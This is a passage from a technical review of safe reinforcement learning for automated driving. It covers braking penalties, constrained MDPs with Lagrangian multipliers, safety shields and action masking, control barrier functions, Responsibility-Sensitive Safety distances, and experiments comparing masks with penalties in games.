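They also penalized early braking, by 0.1 + 0.001x² for each m/s of speed lost at a distance of x metres from the pedestrian. The penalty for slowing by 1 m/s is 2.6 at 50 m and 0.2 at 10 m. This is nearly the reverse of the 2025 penalty, which increases as the car gets closer to the line.

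The braking and collision penalties can work against each other. If a car travelling at 15 m/s is certain to hit the pedestrian, slowing by 1 m/s reduces the collision penalty by about 0.3. When the car is 20 m from the pedestrian, the same reduction in speed adds a braking penalty of 0.5. Considering only these two effects, the agent should wait until it is about 14 m away before braking. Chae and colleagues nevertheless report that the agent braked fully before the collisions they examined, possibly because even a small chance of avoiding the fixed collision penalty of 100 outweighs the braking penalty.

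The tests covered several warning times, with 10,000 runs at each. The warning time is how long the car would have taken to reach the pedestrian if it had kept its initial speed.

| Warning time | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| 0.9 s | 61.29% |
| 1.1 s | 18.85% |
| 1.3 s | 0.74% |
| 1.5 to 3.9 s | 0% |

Chae and colleagues attribute the collisions to cars that were too fast to stop. This is plausible at the shortest warning, when a car travelling at 16.7 m/s is 15 m from the pedestrian. To stop 3 m short, it must brake within 12 m, but it needs 14.2 m even if the brakes act immediately. However, training used warnings of at least 1.5 s, so the agent may also have handled shorter warnings badly.

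A large penalty does not guarantee that the agent learns from it. In Chae and colleagues' training, collisions were so rare in the stored experience that updates seldom included them, and the agent's performance kept fluctuating. They added a separate store for collisions and drew 10 examples from it for every 32 from the ordinary store. Performance then settled after about 2,000 episodes.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

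Instead of choosing a penalty weight, a designer can set a limit on violations. In a constrained Markov decision process, each step has a cost as well as a reward. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return J_R among those whose expected total cost J_C does not exceed a limit b:

maximize J_R subject to J_C ≤ b

The cost might be 1 for crossing on red and zero at every other step. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a study of motion planning, describes the Lagrangian approach as the most common way to solve such problems. It combines the reward and the constraint in one expression:

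J_R − λ(J_C − b)

Training adjusts the policy to raise this expression and adjusts the multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, to lower it. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains that any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can train the policy if each step's reward r is replaced with r − λc, where c is the step's cost. The multiplier therefore acts as a penalty weight. It tends to rise while the policy violates the constraint and to fall otherwise, as *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

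For example, suppose the limit is 0.2, the measured cost is 0.5, and each update changes the multiplier λ by 0.01 times the difference. Then λ rises by 0.003 per update. If the cost later drops to 0.1, λ falls by 0.001 per update.

This removes the need to guess the weight, but the designer still has to define the cost. If the cost counts every step of braking within Kumar and colleagues' stopping distance, the steady stop from 60 m uses up part of the limit. When the total cost exceeds the limit, λ rises and discourages that stop along with the infeasible ones.

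A limit on the average also permits individual violations. If the limit is 0.01 red-light crossings per approach, then without discounting, a policy can run one light in every hundred and still meet it. The constraint does not distinguish a policy whose violations are spread over all conditions from one that violates only on wet roads, where it might run every light.

Discounting can also hide violations. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 that occurs 161 steps after the start counts as less than 0.2, so a policy that always commits one violation at that point satisfies a limit of 0.2. With steps of 0.04 s, that is only 6.4 s after the start.

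*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* states that the Lagrangian method converges to the optimal policy with unlimited data, because the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version have the same optimal value. Massiani and colleagues show that equal optimal values do not guarantee a safe policy. In their example, an agent can stay safe and earn nothing, or take a risk that earns a reward but leads to failure. The constraint allows it to take the risk 10 per cent of the time. At a penalty multiplier of 10, the reward and the penalty cancel exactly, so the return is the same however often the agent takes the risk. If the multiplier is slightly lower, the best policy is always to take the risk, and if it is slightly higher, the best policy is never to take it.

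In this example, no penalty makes the policy required by the limit the only optimal one. This problem does not arise if the limit is zero and a safe policy exists, because the finite-penalty theorem then applies.

### Violation rates in recent driving studies

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) compares methods including a Lagrangian version of DQN, which it describes as widely used. Two studies of junctions without traffic lights report how often such agents collide or commit other violations, but they don't cover infeasible braking at amber.

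Leng and colleagues trained each agent five times, for 10,000 episodes, and tested it on 500 episodes of each manoeuvre. They counted leaving the road as a collision. The plain SAC agent already had the collision penalty of 50. One variant added a graded penalty for coming within 0.5 m of another vehicle, and another used a Lagrangian multiplier with a cost based on predicted collisions. They also tested constrained policy optimization (CPO), which restricts each policy update in order to stay within a cost limit.

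| Agent | Left turn | Straight on | Right turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 20.4% | 14.6% | 12.6% | 15.9% |
| SAC with extra penalty | 17.6% | 12.8% | 10.6% | 13.7% |
| SAC with Lagrangian multiplier | 17.4% | 11.6% | 8.8% | 12.6% |
| CPO | 38.4% | 20.8% | 18.6% | 25.9% |

Each average is the mean of the three rates in its row (Leng and colleagues print 15.2 per cent for plain SAC). The Lagrangian agent collided least often in all three manoeuvres, but on average it still collided in about one episode in eight. Its average was only 1.1 percentage points below that of the agent with a fixed extra penalty, and the reported spread for each of these two averages was about 4 points. The study therefore gives little evidence that the self-adjusting weight was better than the fixed one.

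Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, used a similar simulated junction. They tested agents in ordinary traffic with random destinations, and on left turns in denser traffic than in training. They counted violations and episodes in which the car froze, meaning it ran out of time without making enough progress. They also tested feasible actor-critic (FAC), a variant of the Lagrangian method with a separate multiplier for each state instead of one for the average.

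| Agent and test | Violations | Frozen | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, random destinations | 21.1% | 3.5% | 75.4% |
| Lagrangian, random destinations | 12.4% | 13.1% | 74.5% |
| FAC, random destinations | 13.6% | 22.1% | 64.4% |
| SAC, dense left turns | 35.3% | 3.3% | 61.3% |
| Lagrangian, dense left turns | 23.1% | 9.4% | 67.8% |
| FAC, dense left turns | 22.3% | 21.6% | 56.1% |

With random destinations, the Lagrangian agent's violation rate was 8.7 percentage points lower than plain SAC's, but it froze in 9.6 points more episodes. It completed about as many crossings as plain SAC, and many of the violations it avoided seem to have become failures to cross. On dense left turns, it had fewer violations and completed more crossings than plain SAC, although nearly a quarter of its episodes still ended in a violation.

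In this study, Li and colleagues assigned a cost of 5 to a collision or to leaving the road, and a smaller cost to driving too close to an obstacle. A 4 per cent chance of an immediate collision would therefore reach the cost limit of 0.2, while discounting would allow a higher chance of a later one. Because the limit is not a permitted violation rate of 20 per cent, the observed rate of 12.4 per cent does not show by itself whether the agent met it.

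FAC's separate multipliers address the weakness of a limit on the average, but they did not reliably reduce violations here. Compared with the ordinary Lagrangian agent, FAC had slightly more violations with random destinations and slightly fewer on dense left turns. It froze in more than a fifth of episodes in both tests and completed fewer crossings than plain SAC.

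## Hard constraints and shields

Penalties and cost limits leave the final choice of action to the agent, whereas a shield overrules the agent or limits its options. The shield's guarantee holds only if its model of the car and its surroundings is right.

Road testing alone can hardly provide the same assurance. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the risk of a fatal accident with a human driver at about one in a million per hour, and suggest that the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. To confirm a rate of one in a billion, a company would have to drive about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed the planning software. They argue that the safety of a car's decisions should rest on a model that engineers can check by proof.

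### The safety check

Krasowski and colleagues describe the check as a function φ(s, a) of a state s and an action a. It equals 1 if the action is verified safe in that state and 0 otherwise. The provably safe actions in a state are those that pass:

A_φ(s) = {a : φ(s, a) = 1}

An action passes only if every state it could lead to meets the safety requirement and has at least one provably safe action. Because of the second condition, a car that starts in a state with a provably safe action and takes only such actions will, by induction, always have another one available.

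For a stationary obstacle, the viability kernel is the set of states where d ≥ v²/2b, with b the maximum deceleration. Full braking keeps a car inside the kernel because it reduces v²/2b by exactly the distance the car covers. Every state inside the kernel therefore has a safe action, so it is enough to check that the next state will also be inside.

When designers cannot compute the whole kernel, they can use a smaller set they know is safe. The check may then reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

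### Where shields came from

Bloem and other researchers proposed attaching a shield to a system to enforce safety while it runs. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues later adapted the idea to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). In their method, the designer writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the level never reaches 100 litres" or "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds". The designer also supplies a simplified model of how the environment can behave.

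An algorithm then treats the problem as a game. In each round, the environment makes any move the model allows, and the controller responds with an action. The controller loses if it ever breaks the requirement. The states from which the controller can win whatever the environment does form the winning region, which plays the same role as the viability kernel. The shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the game in this region.

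Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that must stay below 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, and the outflow may be zero. Once the valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres. The shield therefore blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

A preemptive shield masks unsafe actions before the agent chooses, while a post-posed shield intercepts the agent's choice afterwards. If the agent ranks several actions, the post-posed shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. A post-posed shield has to stay in place after training because the agent's final policy may still contain unsafe actions.

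This method suits small problems. Even the water tank produces a game with 602 states, and Krasowski and colleagues note that the computation needed to construct such a shield grows exponentially with the number of states. For speed and distance, which vary continuously, designers usually use equations of motion instead.

### Three ways to correct an action

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s with a stationary obstacle 35 m ahead. Its maximum deceleration is 4 m/s², and the agent chooses an acceleration a between −4 and +2 m/s² every 0.5 s. During one step, the car covers 7.5 + 0.125a metres, and its speed becomes 15 + 0.5a. The action is safe if the remaining distance is enough for a full stop:

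35 − 7.5 − 0.125a ≥ (15 + 0.5a)²/8

Expanding the square and collecting terms gives

a² + 64a + 20 ≤ 0

The larger root is −32 + √1004 ≈ −0.31, and the smaller is far below −4. The safe actions therefore range from −4 to about −0.31 m/s². The car has 6.9 m more than it needs to stop, but it would travel 7.5 m if it held its speed for another half second.

Now suppose the agent proposes +1 m/s². The shield can correct this in three ways.

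Action replacement usually substitutes a failsafe action, here full braking at −4 m/s². A shield can also pick a safe action at random, but this requires knowing more of the safe set than a single action.

Action projection gives the upper end of the safe range, −0.31 m/s², which is the safe value closest to +1.

Action masking can use a linear mask, which shrinks the full range, 6 m/s² wide, to the safe range, 3.69 m/s² wide. The proposal of +1 lies five sixths of the way up the full range, so it becomes the value five sixths of the way up the safe one:

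−4 + (5/6) × 3.69 ≈ −0.93 m/s²

All three actions are safe, but they leave the car with different choices half a second later.

| Method | Executed action | New speed | Distance left | Safe actions at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement by full braking | −4 m/s² | 13.0 m/s | 28.0 m | −4 to +0.21 m/s² |
| Linear masking | −0.93 m/s² | 14.5 m/s | 27.6 m | −4 to −3.30 m/s² |
| Projection | −0.31 m/s² | 14.8 m/s | 27.5 m | −4 m/s² only |

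Projection changes the agent's proposed action the least, but it takes the car to the edge of the kernel, where full braking is the only safe action left. If the agent keeps proposing to accelerate, the car barely slows at first and then brakes at its limit until it stops at the obstacle. Replacement brakes hard immediately and keeps the 6.9 m margin.

The methods also change which actions the agent tries during training. An untrained agent that picks evenly from the full range would propose an unsafe action 39 per cent of the time in this state. Projection changes each of these to −0.31, and failsafe replacement changes each to −4. Random replacement and linear masking both spread the executed actions evenly over the safe range.

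When an agent chooses from a short list of actions, masking removes the unsafe ones and rescales the probabilities of the rest. For example, if the agent gives accelerations of −4, −2, 0 and +2 m/s² probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and only the first two are safe, masking divides their probabilities by their total of 0.3, so they become one third and two thirds.

### State-dependent action bounds

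The linear mask is a state-dependent action bound, a limit on the agent's output that changes with the situation. In *Enforcing Hard State-Dependent Action Bounds on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen let the agent output a number between −1 and +1, which a fixed formula maps to the range between the current lower and upper bounds. In the 35 m example, −1 maps to −4 m/s² and +1 to −0.31 m/s². During training, they draw the exploratory noise from a distribution that cannot go outside −1 and +1, so exploratory actions stay within the bounds too.

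The mapping saves computing time because it needs no optimization at each step. However, the same output can produce different braking in different states. At 35 m, for example, braking at 2 m/s² is already safe, but the output that normally produces 2 m/s² would produce 2.8 m/s².

De Cooman and colleagues also describe mappings with an anchor, an output that always produces the same action. For example, a designer might want zero output to mean zero acceleration. This works only if the anchored action is within the bounds in every state, and zero acceleration is not, because it is unsafe at 35 m.

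Krasowski and colleagues use a similar linear formula but require the safe range to have the same centre as the full range. The full range here is centred on −1 m/s², so the mask could allow only −1.69 to −0.31 m/s² and would rule out hard braking. At the edge of the kernel, where −4 m/s² is the only safe action, the mask could not allow any action.

A single pair of bounds also fails when the safe actions do not form one continuous range, as can happen at an amber light. Suppose a car is going at the speed limit of 15 m/s, 30 m from the stop line, with two seconds of amber left. If it holds its speed, it reaches the line just as the amber ends. If it brakes at 2.95 m/s² or more for the next half second, it can still stop before the line. If it brakes more gently, it can neither reach the line in time nor stop before it. The safe accelerations are therefore zero and anything from −4 to −2.95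 m/s².

A shield that checks actions individually can block the gentle braking in this case and so prevent the car from braking into the dilemma zone, but only if its model specifies how long the amber will last. If the model allows the light to turn red at any moment, a car less than 28.1 m from the line has no provably safe action.

### Barrier functions and predictive control

With one action and one obstacle, projection is simply a matter of taking the lower of two numbers. A car that also steers, among several other vehicles, needs a more general method. Control barrier functions provide one. The designer chooses a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside, and then limits how fast h may fall:

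dh/dt ≥ −γh

The constant γ is positive and is unrelated to the discount factor, which has the same symbol. As the car approaches the edge of the safe set, h approaches zero, and so does the rate at which h is allowed to fall. The car therefore cannot cross the edge.

For the stationary obstacle, a natural choice is h = d − v²/2b, the distance the car has to spare. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate a, so dh/dt = −v(1 + a/b). The condition then becomes an upper limit on the acceleration:

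a ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

At 35 m, h is 6.875 m, and the limit depends on γ.

| γ, per second | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3.08 m/s² |
| 1 | −2.17 m/s² |
| 2 | −0.33 m/s² |
| 3 | +1.5 m/s² |

A low γ makes the car brake early. The last row is unsafe because the exact limit for a 0.5 s step is −0.31. The barrier condition describes continuous control, but the agent holds each action for a whole step. Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, therefore caps γ at one divided by the step length, which is 2 in this example. Her default of 3 is well within the cap for her 0.04 s steps, but using it with 0.5 s steps would lose the guarantee.

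Wang uses such conditions for motorway driving, covering the vehicles ahead and behind, the lane or road edges, the speed limit and the tyres' total grip. Each condition is linear in the car's controls, so quadratic programming, a standard method, can find the allowed action closest to the agent's. Finding a suitable h is harder, especially when obstacles move.

Model predictive control, which makes a new plan at every step, can also compute the projection. It finds action sequences that end in a safe terminal set, where the car can remain safe indefinitely, and picks the one whose first action is closest to the agent's proposal. The car executes only that first action.

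The length of the plan can affect the result. Suppose the plan for the car at 35 m must end with the car at rest. Seven steps of full braking remove only 14 m/s, so no seven-step plan exists. With eight steps, the first action must be −2 m/s² or lower for the car to stop in time. With nine, distance is the only limit, and the first action can be as high as −0.31 m/s². If the terminal set is instead the viability kernel, one step is enough.

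### The safe distance to a moving car

A moving car in front is less dangerous than a stationary obstacle because it also needs some distance to stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye calculate the required gap with a model they call Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Their rule for a single lane is that a car must never hit the one in front.

The analysis assumes the worst case within the following limits. The leader, travelling at v_f, suddenly brakes at up to b_f. The rear car, travelling at v_r, takes a response time ρ to react and may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at b_r or harder.

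During the response time, the rear car covers v_rρ + aρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. It then needs (v_r + aρ)²/2b_r to stop, while the leader covers v_f²/2b_f. The safe distance is the difference between the two cars' stopping distances, or zero if the difference is negative:

d_min = v_rρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/2b_r − v_f²/2b_f

Comparing where the cars stop is enough because b_r is lower than b_f by assumption in the model. Once the two cars have the same speed, the leader slows faster, so the gap keeps shrinking until both stop. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both have stopped.

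For two cars at 15 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, a = 2, b_r = 4 and b_f = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 7.75 m while responding and 32 m while braking. The leader stops in 14.1 m, so the safe distance is 25.7 m. If the leader were stationary, the safe distance would be 39.75 m, the same as the shortest distance in the earlier example at which every action up to +2 m/s² is safe for one step.

When the gap falls below d_min, the rear car may accelerate up to the limit during the response time, and must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again. The proof is by induction. A collision can only happen after the gap has become unsafe, and the formula guarantees that a rear car that responds correctly will not hit the car in front during any unsafe period.

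When several cars are nearby, the controller can compute an upper limit on its acceleration for each one separately and obey the lowest. This works because none of the single-lane rules requires a car to speed up. A rule that made a car accelerate away from a fast follower could conflict with braking for the car in front.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) supports the single-lane result with a machine-checked proof that cars following the longitudinal RSS rules do not collide. It expresses the RSS model in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. It also derives monitors from this formal model to measure how well a simulation agrees with it.

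The override in the 2025 intersection study uses a simpler formula, with the same maximum deceleration for both cars and no acceleration during the reaction time.

The rear car cannot determine how hard the leader can brake, so the designer has to choose b_f. The table shows the effect of this choice for two cars at 15 m/s. The last column assumes that every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly the safe distance.

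| Hardest braking assumed for the leader | Safe distance | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 21.0 m | 2,080 |
| 8 m/s² | 25.7 m | 1,760 |
| 10 m/s² | 28.5 m | 1,610 |
| No limit | 39.75 m | 1,210 |

If the designer assumes the leader brakes at no more than 6 m/s² and it brakes at 10 m/s², the gap is up to 7.5 m too short. If the designer assumes no limit, the gap must allow for the leader stopping instantly, and the lane carries about 40 per cent fewer cars than in the first row. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because they determine what road users may assume about one another.

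### When the model is wrong

The calculation for the car at 35 m depends on a maximum deceleration of 4 m/s². If the road is wet and allows only 3 m/s², the car needs 37.5 m to stop. It is already outside the safe set and no action is safe, but a shield that still uses 4 m/s² will approve actions.

The correction method then affects how badly the car crashes. Suppose the agent keeps proposing +1 m/s². Failsafe replacement commands full braking from the start, and the car hits the obstacle at 3.9 m/s. Projection follows the wrong model and slows the car at only 0.31 m/s² for the first half second. Even if the car then brakes as hard as the road allows, it hits the obstacle at 7.4 m/s.

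Sensing errors have a similar effect. If the sensors report 35 m and 15 m/s when the true values are 34 m and 15.3 m/s, the car can still stop, but the highest safe action is −1.46 m/s² instead of −0.31 m/s². If the shield projects to −0.31 m/s², the car leaves the safe set within half a second and hits the obstacle at 4.3 m/s, even if it then brakes at its full 4 m/s². A shield offers no protection against an obstacle that the sensors miss.

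The proof by Alshiekh and colleagues explicitly assumes the same condition, that the environment behaves as the model allows. In their water-tank game, any observation that contradicts the model leads to a state that counts as permanently won. A shield built from that game would then allow every action, although a designer could add an alarm or a fallback for this case.

### When full braking is not a safe fallback

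The induction for the stationary obstacle works because full braking is always available and safe, but other traffic can make full braking unsafe. Suppose the car at 15 m/s still has a stationary obstacle 35 m ahead, and another car is following 17 m behind at the same speed. The following driver takes 1.5 s to react after the car in front starts to brake, then brakes at 4 m/s², so the following car needs 50.6 m to stop.

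If the first car takes the failsafe action and brakes fully, it stops after 28.1 m. That leaves the follower only 45.1 m, and it hits the first car at a relative speed of about 6 m/s. If the first car instead spreads its braking over the whole 35 m, at 3.2 m/s², the follower has 52 m and stops in time.

With the follower only 10 m behind, no action avoids both collisions. The first car can use at most 35 m to stop, so the follower has at most 45 m. A projection that requires the car to avoid both collisions therefore has no solution.

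Full braking can also be the wrong fallback at a junction, for instance when the vehicle is too close to an amber light to stop before it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff list an earlier RSS-based method for junctions as having no guarantee because it assumes that braking there is always safe.

A shield therefore needs a fallback for states where its calculation has no solution. Krasowski and colleagues describe predictive controllers that continue with the plan from the previous step, which ends in a safe state. This works if the lack of a solution is temporary and the assumptions behind that plan still hold. Wang and Althoff's method does the same or switches to an emergency planner, which tries to reduce the harm of a collision instead of ruling it out.

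Wang relaxes the constraints in a fixed order. The car first gives up the full safe distance to the vehicle behind and tries only to avoid contact within the planning period. If the problem still has no solution, the car is allowed more than one time step to return to the safe set. This can happen when another driver cuts in illegally and leaves a gap that the car cannot restore within 0.04 s. The relaxed problem gives the controller a usable action, but the original guarantee does not apply while the constraints are relaxed.

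### Allowing for error, and for other drivers

Designers can address many of these problems by deliberately overestimating the uncertainty. Wang and Althoff start from a set of states that covers every measurement error within stated limits, then use reachability analysis to calculate everywhere the car could go. They do the same for other road users, assuming that those users obey traffic rules and stay within acceleration limits. If the shield detects that a driver has broken an assumption, it updates or drops that assumption for the next prediction.

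The shield accepts an action only if the car stays clear of all predicted positions and can end in a state that is safe indefinitely. The vehicle model can be much simpler than a real car as long as its predictions include everything the real car might do. Wang and Althoff recommend testing this against recordings of the real car.

In the 35 m example, a shield that allows for errors of 1 m and 0.3 m/s would assume the worst case, 34 m and 15.3 m/s, and limit the agent's acceleration to −1.46 m/s². If it also had to work on a road that allows only 3 m/s² of braking, it would begin to restrict the agent about 53 m from the obstacle instead of 39.75 m. This would keep the car out of the state that has no safe action. On a dry road with accurate sensors, most of this caution is unnecessary.

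Too much caution can stop a car from making progress. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car that stays safe by changing lanes only if no other driver would have to adjust. In dense traffic, it might never find a gap. At a T-junction, a simple distance rule could make cars on the main road slow down for every car approaching on the side road. They therefore add rules about who has priority, which makes the safety guarantee depend on other drivers giving way.

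Krasowski and colleagues recommend probabilistic methods for errors that have no reliable upper limit, though these methods may occasionally let an unsafe action through. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) studies probabilistic safety guarantees for Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical model of reinforcement-learning problems.

No shield can rule out every collision. A car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop one of them from swerving into it, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car could avoid such situations only by staying in the car park. They aim instead for a car that never causes an accident and that compensates for reasonable mistakes by others. Wang and Althoff similarly guarantee "legal safety", which holds as long as other road users obey traffic law.

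This narrower guarantee determines who is responsible for the collision with the follower but does not prevent the collision. At 15 m/s, a driver who needs 1.5 s to react should stay at least 22.5 m behind a car that can brake equally hard. The follower at 17 m is too close, so the car in front can brake fully without violating the guarantee, even though gentler braking would have avoided the crash. RSS partly addresses this with an extra rule that a car must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. A shield that simply replaces unsafe actions with full braking does not follow that rule.

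## What experiments show about penalties, masks and shields

Penalties, masks and shields each change the experience from which an agent learns. It takes experiments to find out how well the agent learns with them, even when a proof can establish that a shield keeps a car safe. Researchers have measured these effects in computer games and in standard control problems, such as balancing a pendulum, so applying the results to a braking car involves some inference.

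### Penalties and masks in a strategy game

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) compared penalties with masks in μRTS, a simplified strategy game on a square grid. The agent had to harvest resources. It received a reward of 1 when a worker picked up a resource and another 1 when the worker brought it back to base. Each game lasted up to 200 steps.

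For every action, the agent first had to choose the square of the unit it would command. Usually only two squares held a unit it could use, so a random choice was valid 12.5 per cent of the time on a 4 × 4 map but only 0.35 per cent of the time on a 24 × 24 map. Huang and Ontañón could therefore enlarge the map to greatly increase the number of invalid actions without changing the task.

Huang and Ontañón trained agents with PPO for 500,000 steps and repeated each experiment with four random seeds. Some agents received a penalty for each invalid action. Others had a mask that limited them to valid units to command and valid targets to attack. The table gives the average return at the end of training, where 40 counts as solving the task. For the last row, they trained agents with the mask and tested them without it.

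| Treatment of invalid actions | 4 × 4 | 10 × 10 | 16 × 16 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 30.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of 0.01 | 40.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 30.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Penalty of 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Mask | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 |
| Mask in training only | 33.53 | 25.93 | 17.32 | 17.37 |

On the smallest map, the agent with a penalty of 0.01 eventually did as well as the agent with the mask, but it needed 14 per cent of the training time to solve the task, compared with 9 per cent for the masked agent. On every larger map, no agent with a penalty averaged a reward above 1, the reward for picking up a single resource.

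Huang and Ontañón emphasize that these agents struggled to find even their first reward. Agents with a mask found it within about 400 steps on every map, while agents with a penalty took between 2,200 and 17,000 steps on the three larger maps. Slowness in finding the first reward cannot be the whole explanation, because agents with a penalty found it about as quickly on the 16 × 16 map as on the 4 × 4 map, where some of them went on to solve the task.

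By the end of training on the 10 × 10 map, agents with a penalty almost never chose an invalid unit, but they also collected almost nothing. A penalty of 1 had this effect even on the smallest map, and Huang and Ontañón attribute it to reduced exploration. The constrained agents that avoided violations at junctions by failing to cross behaved similarly.

When Kumar and colleagues' car is too close to the line to stop, every braking command is infeasible, but the agent can still choose an acceleration between 0 and +2 m/s², which is a third of its range. An untrained agent that chose uniformly from its full range would avoid the penalty more often than an untrained agent in this game would pick a valid unit, even on the smallest map. The failure on large maps is therefore weak evidence against a braking penalty. The method's sensitivity to the size of the penalty is more relevant, since on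 the 4 × 4 map it succeeded with a penalty of 0.01 and failed completely with a penalty of 1.

The experiment also showed that a mask has to be applied in the learning update as well as in the choice of action. Suppose an agent has four actions with equal scores, one of them invalid, and picks a valid action that earns a return of 1. The standard update raises the chosen action's score by 0.75 units and lowers the other three scores, including the invalid action's, by 0.25 each. If the update includes the mask, the chosen action's score rises by 0.67, the scores of the other two valid actions fall by 0.33 each, and the invalid action's score does not change.

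When Huang and Ontañón applied the mask when choosing actions but not when updating the policy, agents still learned the task on most maps. But the policy changed much more between updates, and on the 24 × 24 map agents took 49 per cent of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18 per cent when the update also used the mask.

### How learning in one state suppresses an action in another

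Agents can also learn to avoid an action too widely. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) explain how this happens when training uses no mask. Each time an agent tries an invalid action, training lowers that action's score in the current state. Because the neural network uses the same weights for every state, the update can also lower the action's score in states the agent has not yet reached, including states where the action is essential.

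Their example is a corridor with a staircase at the end. The action "descend" does nothing in the corridor, so the agent learns to avoid it there. By the time it reaches the staircase, where descending is the only way forward, the agent may hardly ever try the action.

Their proof assumes that the policy gives each action a score

z_a(s) = φ(s) · w_a

Here φ(s) lists the features of state s, and w_a lists the weights for action a. The probability of choosing an action is proportional to the exponential of its score. At the start, each of the n actions has probability 1/n.

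The result needs two conditions. In every state the agent visits, the invalid action must have a lower expected return than the best valid action. And the features of the unvisited state, s*, must overlap with those of the visited states, so that a change learned in the visited states carries over to s*. If both conditions hold for T updates, the probability of choosing the action in s* is at most

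π_T(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K) / n

where K is the total amount by which these updates have lowered the action's score in s*. The contribution of a single update is

κ = η φ(s*) · E[π(a | s) |A(s, a)| φ(s)]

The learning rate η sets the size of each update, and E is the average over visited states. The advantage A(s, a) is the action's expected return minus the policy's average return in that state. An update therefore suppresses the action more if the agent still tries it often, if it is much worse than the alternatives, or if the visited states resemble s*.

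The proof relies on the score changes for all the actions in a state adding up to zero. If the starting scores are zero, the sum of their exponentials starts at n, the number of actions, and cannot fall below that value because the exponential function curves upwards. The suppressed action contributes e^(−K) to the sum, so its probability is at most e^(−K)/n. With 43 actions and K = 5, the probability falls from 0.023 to at most 0.00016.

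Zabounidis and colleagues describe suppression as growing exponentially with the number of training steps, but the theorem alone does not establish this. The bound shrinks exponentially with K, but K may grow more and more slowly. Each update adds to K in proportion to the probability that the agent still gives to the action in the visited states, and that probability falls during training.

Designers often add a bonus for keeping the distribution of actions spread out, which puts a floor under the probability:

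exp(−r_max / (β(1 − γ)))

Here r_max is the largest possible reward per step, β is the weight of the bonus and γ is the discount factor. With r_max = 1, β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the floor is e^(−10,000), which offers no practical protection. A larger β raises the floor but slows learning.

### Measured suppression

Zabounidis and colleagues tested the theory in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, over a billion steps of training. Without a mask, the probability that an agent would descend a staircase when it could fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million steps and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. With a mask, it was between about 0.5 and 1. In a corridor task from the game MiniHack, which has 11 actions, the probability of opening a door within reach also fell, from 0.09 to below 0.001.

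The agents without masks later recovered much of the lost ground. The table gives their final returns in Craftax for three types of network.

| Network | Without a mask | With a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 26.9 | 30.4 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 |
| Hybrid with a transformer | 43.9 | 45.6 |

The mask raised the final return by 13 per cent for the simplest network and by about 4 per cent for the other two. In an easier version of Craftax, the hybrid network did slightly better without a mask. Suppression seems mainly to have slowed training. In the corridor task, the hybrid network needed 84 per cent of the training steps to reach the maximum return without a mask and 63 per cent with one. The size of this difference is uncertain because there were only four seeds, with a spread of about 11 points.

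These experiments did not test large penalties. Invalid actions in Craftax had no effect, and in the corridor task the default penalty for them was 0.01. The theory suggests that a larger penalty would make suppression worse, because it would increase the disadvantage of the invalid action and therefore the size of each update. This would fit the poor results of Huang and Ontañón's agents with a penalty of 1, but Huang and Ontañón did not measure suppression. Zabounidis and colleagues cite a 2023 study of strategy games in which masking outperformed penalties by more than 50 per cent.

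Masks also have a drawback, because the agent never has to learn which actions are valid. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the masks after training, returns in Craftax fell to −0.9, from between 30 and 46. Huang and Ontañón's agents kept between 43 and 84 per cent of their return without the masks, but on the 24 × 24 map they tried to command an empty square in about 150 of 200 steps.

To reduce this dependence, Zabounidis and colleagues trained the network to predict which actions were valid while it learned the task with a mask. They gave more weight to prediction errors that would change the agent's behaviour. When the network later used its own predictions instead of the true mask, it scored 43.2 in Craftax, close to the 43.9 of the agent trained without a mask. With the true mask it scored 48.8, more than the agent trained with a mask alone.

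A learned mask of this kind cannot enforce a hard constraint, even though its predictions were about 99 per cent accurate. A car controller that makes 25 decisions a second and gets one in a hundred wrong would make an error every four seconds on average.

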